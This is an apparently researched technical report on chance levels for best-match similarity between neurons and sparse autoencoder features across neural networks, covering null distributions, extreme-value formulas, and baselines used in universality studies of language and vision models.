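# Chance levels for best-match similarity between units of different neural networks

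## What is being matched, and why does the best match need a baseline?

Researchers use best-match similarity to test whether two neural networks have learned the same units. For each unit in one network, they search the other network for the unit that behaves most like it and record how similar the two are. Because the search keeps the best of many candidates, often thousands, it returns a positive score even for networks that have nothing in common. The chance level is the score that luck alone would produce. Without knowing it, researchers can't tell whether a best match of, say, 0.4 is evidence of a shared unit.

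Most such searches test the universality hypothesis. In *Zoom In*, an essay on the insides of image-recognition networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated it as the claim that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks". A feature here is a property of the input that the network detects, such as a curve, and a circuit is a group of features with the weights that connect them. If the claim holds, much of what researchers learn by dissecting one model applies to others. Olah and colleagues called it speculative and had only anecdotal evidence, such as curve detectors found in four different vision architectures. Best-match scores could let researchers count how many features recur across models instead of relying on anecdotes.

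### Neurons and dictionary features

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each containing many neurons. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, adds a constant, and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that input. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a neuron in a language model has one activation per token. Running a million tokens through the model therefore produces a column of a million numbers for each neuron.

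Neurons are the obvious units to compare, but many are hard to interpret individually. Olah and colleagues describe a polysemantic neuron, meaning one that responds to several unrelated things, in the vision network InceptionV1. It responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. One proposed cause of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations (a particular mixture of neurons) rather than its own neuron. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) starts from this hypothesis. If it is right, two networks could have the same features but few neurons in one that resemble neurons in the other.

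A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for recovering those directions. It is a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of one layer of a finished model, and its task is to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, write the decomposition as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i, \qquad f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathbf{e}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}) + c_i\big)$$

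Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the layer's activation vector on one token, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector, $c_i$ is a constant, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each dictionary entry $i$, called a dictionary feature, has an encoder vector $\mathbf{e}_i$ that detects it, a decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ of length one that gives its direction, and an activation $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ on every token. Training rewards accurate reconstruction while holding most activations at zero, either by penalizing their sum or by keeping only the $k$ largest.

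A dictionary normally has many more features than the layer has neurons. Bricken and colleagues concentrated on 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons. In the dictionaries used in *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how the output language of multilingual models is determined, hundreds of features are active at a time out of 10,000 to 100,000. In this report, a "unit" is either one neuron or one dictionary feature, depending on which a study compares.

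### Two ways to score a pair

Activation correlation is the Pearson correlation between two units' activations over the same inputs. If unit $i$ of network A has activation $a_{it}$ on input $t$, and unit $j$ of network B has activation $b_{jt}$, then over $n$ inputs

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{t}(a_{it}-\bar a_i)(b_{jt}-\bar b_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t}(a_{it}-\bar a_i)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{t}(b_{jt}-\bar b_j)^2}}$$

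where the bars denote averages. The value is 1 when the two units rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 when they have no linear relation. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, chose correlation because it does not depend on the scale of the activations. They also checked it against mutual information, a measure that picks up nonlinear dependence as well, and in the first layer seven of the eight best-matched pairs stayed the same.

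Decoder cosine needs no inputs at all. It is the cosine of the angle between two features' decoder vectors:

$$\cos(\mathbf{d}_i,\mathbf{d}'_j) = \frac{\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{d}'_j}{\lVert\mathbf{d}_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{d}'_j\rVert}$$

The research post *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* compares two dictionaries for the language model GPT-2 and reports that decoder cosine agrees closely with an activation-based measure while taking far less computation. That agreement holds for similar features, but it doesn't show whether the measures agree for dissimilar features, which are the ones that matter for a chance level.

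The cosine is meaningful only when both vectors lie in the same space. Each coordinate of a decoder vector corresponds to one dimension of the layer whose activations the SAE reconstructs, so two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model have matching coordinates. Layers from different models may differ in width (the small language models Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m have 512 and 768 dimensions), which leaves the cosine undefined. Even if the widths are equal, the coordinates need not correspond, because each model learns its own basis, as Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) point out in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. Two features from different models could both detect French text and still have decoder vectors at right angles.

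Between models, then, researchers normally compare what units do on shared inputs. This is simple with images, but with text the tokens have to line up, so Lan and colleagues compare only models that use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoid this restriction with an aligner. It extends a window in each model's token stream until all the windows decode to the same string, then reads each model's activation at the last token of its window.

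### The matching procedure

With a similarity score in hand, the usual procedure runs as follows.

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record every unit's activation on each input. For two dictionaries on one model, collect the decoder vectors instead.
2. Compute the similarity of every pair, and fill a matrix with one row per unit of network A and one column per unit of network B.
3. Take the largest entry in each row. This is the unit's best-match similarity.
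4. Choose a threshold and count the rows whose maximum passes it.
5. Report the share that passed, which is the match rate, or else report the mean or median of the maxima. For decoder cosines the mean has a name of its own, mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS).

The result depends on which network supplies the rows. In the GPT-2 comparison in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, one dictionary has 768 features and the other has 1,536, so the search gives 768 maxima when the smaller dictionary supplies the rows and 1,536 when the larger one does. Several rows may also have their maximum in the same column, unless the researcher adds a rule against shared matches.

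Li and colleagues set the pattern. They trained four networks of one architecture on the ImageNet image collection from different random starting weights, recorded each unit over the validation images, and took the row maxima of the correlation matrix for each layer, alongside a stricter one-to-one pairing. Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018), in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, carried the idea over to language. They had 18 translation models: three for each of five target languages, and three more that merely copied English. From each they took the 500 neurons of the encoder's top layer. Their MaxCorr score for neuron $i$ of model $m$ is

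$$\mathrm{MaxCorr}(x_i^{m}) = \max_{j,\;m'\neq m}\big|\rho(x_i^{m},x_j^{m'})\big|$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation. The maximum runs over every neuron of every other model, so each neuron has 17 × 500 = 8,500 candidates. The absolute value lets a neuron match its mirror image, and this does happen: a neuron in an English–Arabic model that tracks verb tense had its closest French counterpart at −0.69. It also gives luck two ways to produce a high score. A companion score, MinCorr, takes the best match in each other model separately and keeps the weakest of these, which is more demanding but still has a maximum inside it.

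Bau and colleagues used MaxCorr to rank neurons rather than to count matches, and they tested the ranking by switching neurons off. In an English–Spanish model, zeroing the 50 highest-ranked neurons lowered BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for the 50 lowest-ranked. Inflation by chance distorts a ranking less than a count. If chance raises all 500 scores by a similar amount, their order hardly changes, but many more may pass a fixed threshold.

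Later studies kept the row maximum and enlarged the search. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used 100 million tokens to compare neurons across five training runs of GPT-2. *Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) used one million tokens to match SAE features between Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba, which has a different architecture.

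| Study | Units | Candidates for each unit | Use of the maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Channels of convolutional layers | 96 to 384 | Averaged by layer |
| Bau and colleagues | Neurons of translation encoders | 8,500 | Ranking of neurons |
| Bricken and colleagues | SAE features of one-layer language models | 4,096 | Median |
| Gurnee and colleagues | Neurons of GPT-2 medium | 98,304 in each of four models | Count above a threshold, after subtracting a baseline |
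| Wang and colleagues | SAE features from all layers | 589,824 | Mean and distribution |

The procedure is still in use. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) pairs neurons that are each other's best match under Pearson correlation, and Ognev and colleagues compare their shared dictionary against best-correlation matching of separately trained SAEs.

### Why the maximum is biased upward

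A unit in network A and an unrelated unit in network B have a true correlation of zero. If we record both on $n = 101$ independent images, their measured correlation will scatter around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1} = 0.1$, because the sample is finite. It will exceed 0.3 only about once in a thousand tries.

Suppose a researcher now compares the same unit with 1,000 unrelated units that are also independent of one another. Each correlation still averages zero, but the probability that at least one exceeds 0.3 is now roughly 70%, and the largest averages about 0.32. A researcher who reports only the largest correlation will therefore report a match of about 0.32, on average, even though the two networks share nothing.

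Each correlation in this example is unbiased, but the row maximum is biased upward because it selects the candidate with the highest correlation, which may be high by chance. This bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of independent inputs. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) describes the same effect in studies that compare whole layers. Such studies often search all pairs of layers and report the best pair, so deeper models can look more alike simply because they have more layers to pair. Decoder cosines need a baseline too. The post *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal* found best-match cosines clustered near 1 and near 0.3, and the distribution of the low group matched what random vectors give.

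A null distribution is the distribution a score would have if a stated kind of relation between the networks were absent. The chance level is the typical value of that distribution, or a high percentile of it when the purpose is to decide whether a score is surprising. The null distribution must be computed for the same score that the study reports. In the example, the null distribution for a single correlation is centred on 0, while the one for the best of 1,000 is centred near 0.32. If we judged the best of 1,000 by the null distribution for a single correlation, we would call practically every unrelated unit a match. Gröger and colleagues therefore repeat the whole search, including taking the maximum, each time they draw from the null.

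A threshold does not by itself provide a chance level. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, count a feature as shared when its encoder and decoder have the same match in the other SAE and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7. By that rule, two SAEs trained on the same layer of Pythia-160M, differing only in random starting weights, share 42% of their features. The 0.7 cut-off is based on how the data split into a high group and a low group. Gurnee and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 on a corrected correlation and say that no principled threshold exists.

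### What "chance" can mean

The definition of a null distribution leaves open which relation is absent, and the published baselines fill that gap differently.

The weakest null assumes no relation between the networks. Gröger and colleagues produce it by shuffling which input of one network goes with which input of the other, which removes the correspondence but keeps each network's activations. A score above this level shows that both networks react to something in the same inputs, which can happen even without training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) measures how far the dimensions of one vision model's object representations recur in others. Random noise scored 0.030 against trained models, while untrained networks reached 0.223 against each other. A score of 0.223 is therefore far above chance for the claim that networks have something in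 common, but it is the chance level for the claim that they have learned something in common.

A stricter null hypothesis is that the networks hold related information but their individual neurons do not line up. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues replace the neurons of a layer with random mixtures of them and run the search again. They call the real best-match correlation minus the best correlation among the mixtures the excess correlation. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons had an excess above 0.5. A neuron that random mixtures match about as well does not count as universal under this test, however high its raw correlation.

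In language models, two units may also match only because they respond to the same token. Both networks read the same tokens, so a feature that fires on every comma will have a near-perfect match in any dictionary that also contains a comma feature. Wang and colleagues inspected their matched pairs and found that those with correlations close to 1 mostly fired on single tokens, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word prefix. Features with more complex meanings mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. The highest scores therefore came mostly from the least interesting features. Neither shuffled inputs nor random mixtures would have flagged these matches, because the correlation is real, even though it reflects only the input text.

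Olah and colleagues raised a related worry about images before researchers used any of these baselines on language models. They noted that a detector for fur texture and a detector for dog bodies would correlate strongly over a set of photographs but would still be importantly different features.

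## How similar is the best match among unrelated units?

The weakest null hypothesis is that units match by pure luck, and it is the only one whose chance level can be calculated from mathematics alone. Suppose one unit's vector is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever the other network contains. The score of its best match then depends on the dimension $d$ of the space and the number $p$ of candidates.

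### The cosine between two random directions

Fix one vector of length one in $d$ dimensions and draw another at random. The cosine $t$ between them is the height of the random vector along the fixed one. All the vectors at height $t$ lie on a smaller sphere of radius $\sqrt{1-t^2}$, whose area is proportional to $(1-t^2)^{(d-2)/2}$. A thin band of heights around $t$ covers a strip of the big sphere, and because the surface slopes there, the strip is wider than the band by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1-t^2}$. Multiplying the two gives the density of the cosine:

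$$f(t) = \frac{\Gamma(d/2)}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\Gamma\!\left(\frac{d-1}{2}\right)}\,(1-t^2)^{(d-3)/2}, \qquad -1 \le t \le 1$$

The fraction in front, in which $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, makes the total probability equal to 1. In three dimensions the exponent is zero, so every cosine from −1 to 1 is equally likely. In more dimensions the cosines cluster around zero, with a standard deviation of exactly $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.088 for $d = 128$ and 0.016 for $d = 4{,}096$. For large $d$ the curve is close to a normal distribution, but with thinner tails because no cosine can exceed 1.

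### The best of p candidates

Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a single random cosine is at most $t$. The best of $p$ independent candidates is at most $t$ only if all of them are, so

$$P(\text{best match} \le t) = F(t)^p$$

This is the full null distribution of a best-match cosine. Most statistics libraries can evaluate it directly, because $t\sqrt{d-1}/\sqrt{1-t^2}$ follows Student's t distribution with $d-1$ degrees of freedom.

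For $d = 128$ and $p = 1{,}024$, the median of the best match is the value of $t$ where $F(t)^{1024} = 0.5$. From the density above, this is $t = 0.279$, which a single random cosine exceeds with a probability of about 0.00068. The mean is slightly higher, at 0.283, because the distribution of the maximum has a longer right tail.

A shorter formula shows what drives the result. For large $d$, a random cosine exceeds $z/\sqrt{d}$ with a probability of roughly $e^{-z^2/2}$, leaving out a factor that changes slowly. Among $p$ candidates we expect about one above the level where $p\,e^{-z^2/2} = 1$. Solving for $z$ gives

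$$\text{best match} \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{d}}$$

The chance level is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates and inversely proportional to the square root of the dimension. Going from a thousand candidates to a million therefore raises it by about 40%, and quadrupling the dimension halves it.

Taking the absolute value of each similarity has the same effect on the best chance match as doubling the number of candidates. With 1,024 candidates in 128 dimensions, it raises the average best match from 0.283 to 0.299. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) takes absolute values when it compares dictionaries from different training runs.

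### A correlation is a cosine too

The same mathematics applies to activation correlations. The Pearson correlation of two units over $n$ inputs is the cosine between their activation vectors after each vector is centred by subtracting its mean from every entry. The entries of a centred vector sum to zero, which removes one dimension, so a correlation over $n$ inputs is a cosine in $n-1$ dimensions. Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, uses this identity to treat the largest of many spurious correlations as a problem about points on a sphere.

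A unit's centred activation vector points in a uniformly random direction only if the unit's activations are independent draws from a normal distribution. Only one of the two units has to meet this condition, because the angle between a vector and a uniformly random direction has the same distribution whatever the vector is.

The identity is easy to check with very small samples. *Phase Transition in Limiting Distributions of Coherence of High-Dimensional Random Matrices* (Cai and Jiang, 2011) notes that with four observations, the correlation of two unrelated normal variables is uniform between −1 and 1. The density above gives the same result, because four observations leave three dimensions, where it is flat. With two observations, every correlation is either −1 or 1, so any two units match perfectly up to sign.

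The table applies $F(t)^p$ to three searches among decoder vectors and to one among correlations.

| Search | Dimension | Candidates | Average best match by luck | 95th percentile | $\sqrt{2\ln p/d}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder cosine, small layer | 128 | 1,024 | 0.283 | 0.336 | 0.329 |
| Decoder cosine, medium layer | 768 | 24,576 | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.162 |
| Decoder cosine, large layer | 4,096 | 131,072 | 0.069 | 0.077 | 0.076 |
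| Correlation over 100 million independent tokens | 99,999,999 | 98,304 | 0.00044 | 0.00049 | 0.00048 |

The short formula overestimates the average best match by 9 to 16%. It is much closer to the 95th percentile, and in all four rows only about 7 or 8 unrelated units in 100 would have a best match above it. The formula is too high because the derivation left out a slowly changing factor, which makes large cosines rarer than $e^{-z^2/2}$ by a factor of around ten at these levels.

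A best-match cosine of 0.3 is thus unremarkable in a layer of 128 neurons. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, it lies 19 standard deviations from zero, so chance would almost never produce it, even with 131,072 candidates.

### Where pure noise matters

The best correlation among unrelated units can be high when there are few inputs. With 98,304 unrelated candidates, a unit's best correlation averages 0.42 over 100 independent inputs, 0.14 over 1,000 and 0.044 over 10,000. Gene-expression studies have the same problem because they often have small samples and many candidates. In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) search 47,292 gene readings, each taken in 90 people, for ones that predict the activity of one gene. If all those readings were independent noise, the best one would still typically have a correlation of about 0.44 in absolute value with that gene's activity.

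In the same example, a standard selection method picked 25 readings, and their best weighted sum correlated with the target at 0.92. Fan and colleagues point out that this figure should be compared with the correlation for the best combination of 25 noise variables, which can be far higher than for the best single one. Combining candidates also raises the chance level when a researcher predicts one neuron from a mixture of another network's neurons, so the formula for single best matches gives too low a chance level.

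By contrast, studies of language models use so many tokens that the noise level is very low. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 neurons over 100 million tokens. If the tokens were independent, the noise level would be about 0.0004, far below their threshold of 0.5. Neighbouring tokens do depend on one another, but even if only one in a hundred counted as an independent observation, the level would rise only to 0.004. Wang and colleagues compared Pythia with Mamba using a million tokens and 589,824 candidates, for which the formula gives about 0.005.

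Sampling noise can't explain correlations of 0.3 or 0.5 in studies of this size, unless the units fire so rarely that a few tokens determine the score. Two layers that process the same text can still correlate because they share word frequencies, topics or a few dominant directions of activation. Nearly every match would exceed a baseline of pure noise, so a test for these shared causes needs a baseline that keeps some of the real structure and breaks only the relation in question.

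Random directions are just as unlikely to pass a strict threshold on decoder cosines in wide layers. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the probability that any of a million random directions has a cosine of 0.7 or more with a given feature is below one in $10^{100}$. The number of candidates therefore did not inflate the 42% of shared features that Paulo and Belrose found at that cut-off, though other factors might have.

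### The limiting distribution and its failures

Textbooks on extreme values usually replace $F(t)^p$ with a limit. For many well-behaved distributions, one can subtract a suitable centre from the maximum and divide by a suitable scale, and the result approaches the Gumbel distribution, $\exp(-e^{-x})$. Zhang proves a version for the largest absolute cosine $M$ between a random direction and $p$ independent random candidates. As $d$ and $p$ both grow,

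$$P\!\left(\frac{M^2-a}{b} < x\right) \to \exp(-e^{-x}), \qquad a = 1 - c\,p^{-2/(d-1)}, \quad b = \frac{2c}{d-1}\,p^{-2/(d-1)}$$

where $c$ is a correction factor close to 1:

$$c = \left(\frac{d-1}{2}\,B\!\left(\tfrac12,\tfrac{d-1}{2}\right)\sqrt{1-p^{-2/(d-1)}}\right)^{2/(d-1)}$$

and $B$ is the beta function. For 1,024 candidates in 128 dimensions these formulas put the median of $M$ at 0.295, the same as the exact calculation to three decimals. The correction matters even though $c$ is only 1.024 here. Without it, the centre $\sqrt{a}$ would be 0.322 instead of 0.286.

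The Gumbel shape is a poor guide when the dimension is small, because it has no upper end, whereas a cosine stops at 1. In three dimensions the best of 1,000 random cosines averages 0.998, while $\sqrt{2\ln p/d}$ gives 2.15, which no cosine can reach. Zhang handles this with a form that holds for every dimension,

$$\exp\!\left(-\Big(1-\frac{2x}{d-1}\Big)^{(d-1)/2}\right)$$

It has a hard upper end at $x = (d-1)/2$ and approaches the Gumbel distribution only as $d$ grows.

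When the centre and scale come from the normal distribution, the error of the limit also shrinks slowly as the number of candidates $p$ grows. It falls roughly like $1/\ln p$, so halving it requires squaring $p$. Since $F(t)^p$ is easy to compute, there is little reason to rely on the limit in a matching study. The limit is useful when $p$ is so large that simulation takes a lot of computation; Zhang mentions $10^{10}$ candidates.

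Another set of results concerns the largest entry of a whole correlation matrix, which is the relevant score when a researcher displays the most similar pair out of all pairs. Jiang (2004), in *The asymptotic distributions of the largest entries of sample correlation matrices*, takes $p$ unrelated variables observed $n$ times and lets $n$ and $p$ grow in proportion. The largest absolute correlation between any two of them then behaves like

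$$L \approx \sqrt{\frac{4\ln p}{n}}$$

The 2 has become a 4 because there are about $p^2/2$ pairs, and the logarithm of $p^2/2$ is roughly twice that of $p$. If two unrelated dictionaries each have 1,024 features in 128 dimensions, a typical feature's best match has a similarity of 0.28, but the best pair among the million or so in the matrix typically reaches 0.41. The higher figure is the right chance level for a striking example picked from the whole matrix.

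Cai and Jiang show that the classical limit, in which $nL^2 - 4\ln p + \ln\ln p$ settles into a Gumbel-type distribution, holds only if $\ln p$ becomes negligible compared with $\sqrt{n}$. When $\ln p$ is a fixed multiple $\alpha$ of $\sqrt{n}$, the distribution shifts down by $8\alpha^2$. With 1,024 vectors in 128 dimensions, $\ln p$ is 6.9 and $\sqrt{n}$ is 11.3, so the shift is about 3, against a centring term of 25.8. The classical formula is therefore already inaccurate for small dictionaries. If $\ln p$ grows in proportion to $n$, the largest correlation stops shrinking and approaches a constant, $\sqrt{1-e^{-4\beta}}$, where $\beta$ is the ratio of $\ln p$ to $n$. For the best match of a single unit, Zhang obtains $\sqrt{1-e^{-2\beta}}$.

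### Correlated candidates, uneven directions and heavy tails

Real units violate the assumptions behind $F(t)^p$ in several ways, and the errors do not all have the same sign.

Because candidates resemble one another, the formula overstates the chance level, usually only slightly. A large dictionary may have a dozen features for slightly different uses of the comma, and a dozen near-copies provide fewer separate chances for a high match than a dozen independent directions. Fan and colleagues simulated a target unrelated to 1,000 candidates, first with all candidates independent and then with 500 of them correlated with one another at 0.8. With samples of 50, 100 and 200 observations, the distribution of the best correlation changed only modestly, because the typical maximum depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm. Even if the 500 had been exact copies of one variable,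 leaving 501 distinct candidates, the typical maximum would have dropped by only about 6%.

The probability that any of $p$ candidates exceeds $t$ is at most the sum of their separate probabilities, $p\,(1-F(t))$, however the candidates are arranged. Zhang uses this kind of argument to show that, when $p$ and $d$ are large, the best absolute cosine with a uniformly random direction almost never exceeds $\sqrt{1-p^{-2/(d-1)}}$, for any set of candidates. When dependence among candidates is strong enough to matter, Fan and colleagues estimate the null distribution with a multiplier bootstrap, which repeatedly gives each observation a random weight and recomputes the maximum. This preserves the correlations among the candidates.

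The guarantee fails if the vector in search of a match isn't uniformly random. Trained networks use some directions of a layer far more than others, and two dictionaries for the same layer will both favour the busy ones. Suppose that all the vectors of two otherwise unrelated dictionaries lie in the same 100 of 768 dimensions. The best of 24,576 candidates then averages 0.39, not 0.15. When the concentration is less complete, a rough substitute for $d$ is

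$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the dictionary vectors along the $i$-th of their principal directions. This matches the spread of the cosines but not necessarily their tails, so the true chance level may be higher still.

A direction common to all the vectors also raises the chance level. If every vector in both dictionaries has a component of 0.3 along one shared direction, the average cosine between unrelated vectors is 0.09 instead of 0, and the average best match in the 768-dimensional example rises from 0.15 to about 0.22. Uneven use of directions is therefore a more serious problem than similar candidates, because it makes the formula's estimate too low by a large factor.

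The formula is also too low for correlations when activations are heavy-tailed. This means that a few inputs produce values far larger than the rest, as with a dictionary feature that is zero on almost every token. The correlation then depends on those few inputs, so two unrelated units score highly if their largest values happen to fall on the same inputs. If two features each fire once in the whole sample, their correlation is 1 when they fire on the same token and almost 0 otherwise. Jiang's proof excludes such cases by requiring the activations, raised to some power above 30, to have a finite average. Cai and Jiang review later work that weakened this condition, but the result still requires some limit on the tails.

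Heavy tails are harmless as long as one of the two units is normally distributed, as explained earlier. Zhang suggests transforming one variable to make it normal, which suits a neuron whose activations vary continuously. But a dictionary feature with mostly zero activations has thousands of tied values, and no transformation that keeps equal values equal can make it normal. So when the features from both networks are sparse, the number of tokens is a poor measure of how much data supports a correlation.

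### Trained dictionaries against random ones

The formula can be tested on the two clusters of best-match cosines from the previous section, one near 1 and the other near 0.3. The dictionaries came from a layer of 128 neurons in a small language model, and each of 1,024 features was matched to the most similar feature in a larger dictionary of 8,192. For those numbers, $F(t)^p$ gives a chance distribution with a peak at 0.32 and an average of 0.33, so the lower cluster is about where chance alone would put it. The upper cluster is far too high to be due to chance, since fewer than one unrelated feature in 100,000 would have a best match with a cosine above 0.5.

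The match with random vectors reported there comes from comparing histograms of the cosines below 0.5 for trained and simulated dictionaries. Earth mover's distance measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one histogram into another. The distance between the trained histogram and the random ones was within a factor of two of the distances among the random histograms. Doubling the number of random candidates to 16,384 moved the histogram noticeably further than that.

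A feature that detects something real will still score at chance if the other dictionary has no counterpart for it, so a chance-level score does not make a feature meaningless. A feature that scores at chance may equally be dead, meaning that it never fires on the data. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), a study of SAE decoder geometry, stresses that a dead feature keeps its direction and still affects geometric measurements, so two autoencoders that compute the same thing can receive different scores. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* filters out dead features by counting a feature as alive only if the cosine between its encoder and decoder vectors exceeds 0.1.

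The share of features in the upper cluster fell from more than 90% in a 256-feature dictionary to less than 25% in a 4,096-feature dictionary. MMCS averages over both clusters, so it can fall as a dictionary grows even while the number of features with a close match rises, as happened here.

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, 2026) derives the expected MMCS of two random dictionaries from the distribution of the largest of many random cosines, and reports the MMCS of trained dictionaries as a multiple of this chance level. The derived value agrees with simulated random dictionaries to within 0.03% for dimensions from 128 to 1,024, so simulation is unnecessary for this score. The agreement confirms only the algebra, because simulated dictionaries satisfy the derivation's assumptions by construction. Unrelated trained dictionaries may not behave like random ones, and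 the uneven use of directions strongly affects whether they do.

Liu's main experiment uses a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, with $d = 128$. SAEs that start from different random weights and train on its activations stop improving at reconstruction by epoch 20, when their decoder vectors agree no better than random dictionaries would. The MMCS keeps rising for more than 1,000 epochs and levels off at 0.73, or 2.44 times the random value. A researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction error flattened would have wrongly concluded that SAEs find nothing reproducible in this model. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* describes the same pattern. With limited computation, decoder similarity stayed within 1.5% of the random level even though reconstruction seemed to have converged. Longer training raised decoder agreement, but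 agreement between the features' activations lagged behind.

Dividing 0.73 by 2.44 gives a chance level of 0.30, which agrees with the value from $F(t)^p$ for about 2,000 candidates in 128 dimensions. If the matches fell into two clean clusters, as in the small language model, an MMCS of 0.73 would mean that about 61% of the features had a perfect counterpart and the rest matched at chance. The average would be the same if every feature had a mediocre match of 0.73, but that would lead to a very different conclusion about which features to trust.

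Liu repeats the analysis on the language models Pythia-70M, 160M and 410M. In layer 21 of Pythia-410M, Liu varies the dictionary size from 1.3 to 10 times the layer's effective rank, a measure of how many directions its activations really use. With short training, dictionaries seemed to stop being reproducible once this ratio passed a threshold. With enough training, the threshold disappeared and all the dictionaries converged to between 4.3 and 4.7 times the random level.

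Liu's higher multiples for Pythia-410M do not show stronger agreement than the arithmetic model's 2.44, because the two models have different chance levels. The largest possible multiple is 1 divided by the chance level, or about 3.3 in the arithmetic model. Pythia-410M has 1,024 dimensions, and its chance level is only 0.10 to 0.12 for dictionaries of 1,000 to 10,000 features. If Liu's dictionaries are in that range, the multiples correspond to an MMCS of roughly 0.43 to 0.56, below the arithmetic model's 0.73. Multiples of chance are useful for tracking one layer through training, but comparing layers of different widths requires both the raw score and its chance level.

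An average over many features also has a much narrower null distribution than the best match of one feature. In 128 dimensions, the best of 1,024 random cosines has a standard deviation of about 0.03 across features, so the average over 1,024 features has a standard deviation of only about 0.001. An MMCS of 0.29 would therefore be significantly above the chance value of 0.283 statistically, but far too close to it to count as evidence of shared features.

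The closed formula applies only to row maxima. For other scores, the simplest approach is to run the full matching procedure on random dictionaries. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, pairs features one-to-one between training runs. It reports the mean cosine of these pairs alongside the mean for two random dictionaries of the same size.

A random baseline is little help in comparing scores that are all far above it. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) computes a baseline from random unit vectors, then compares SAEs of two sizes trained on a chemistry model. In the model's first layer, the mean best-match cosine was 0.94, and over 80% of the smaller dictionary's features had a match above 0.9. In deeper layers the mean was still about 0.90, but the share above 0.9 fell to 55–65%. Both results are far above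 chance, so comparing them with the baseline would not reveal this drop.

High scores can also arise without any learned agreement. Liu tested resampling, a common training trick that gives dead features new starting weights so they have another chance to learn. The MMCS jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, about three times the random level and higher than the 0.73 that ordinary training took more than 1,000 epochs to reach. It then decayed to below the level of SAEs trained without resampling. Liu attributes the spike to the training dynamics rather than to learned structure.

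Starting weights can have a similar effect. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) examines archetypal SAEs, which build each decoder vector as a weighted average of a fixed set of reference points. If training runs share the reference points and use the standard starting weights, their dictionaries are identical before training, so their MMCS is already 1. The appropriate chance level for these SAEs is therefore the agreement that remains when only the starting point is shared.

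## What does comparison with a randomly rotated layer show?

A baseline of pure noise leaves out the word frequencies, topics and dominant directions that two layers share when they process the same text. To account for these, Gurnee and colleagues built a baseline by randomly mixing the other network's activations.

### The measurement in GPT-2

The main experiment by Gurnee and colleagues used five training runs of GPT-2 medium, labelled a to e, that differ only in their random seeds. Each model's neurons are in its 24 multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, with 4,096 neurons per layer and 98,304 in all. The researchers ran 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large text collection, through all five models. For each neuron in model a, they took the highest correlation with any neuron, in any layer, of each other model.

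For the baseline, they drew a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of normally distributed random numbers for each layer of the other model and multiplied the layer's activations by it. Each row of the matrix turns the whole layer into one random mixture, so there are again 98,304 candidates. The neuron in search of a match stays as it was. Its excess correlation is

$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m\in\{b,c,d,e\}}\Big(\max_{j}\rho_{ij}^{(m)} - \max_{j}\bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big)$$

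where $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. Because both searches are equally large, a neuron can't get a high excess merely because there were many candidates.

The 1,253 neurons of GPT-2 medium with an excess above 0.5 make up 1.27% of the total, though the paper gives the share as 1.23%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that larger models may have fewer universal neurons, but leave the question open. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia-160M and GPT-2 small have the same number of MLP layers, with the same width. GPT-2 small also has more neurons with near-duplicate weights.

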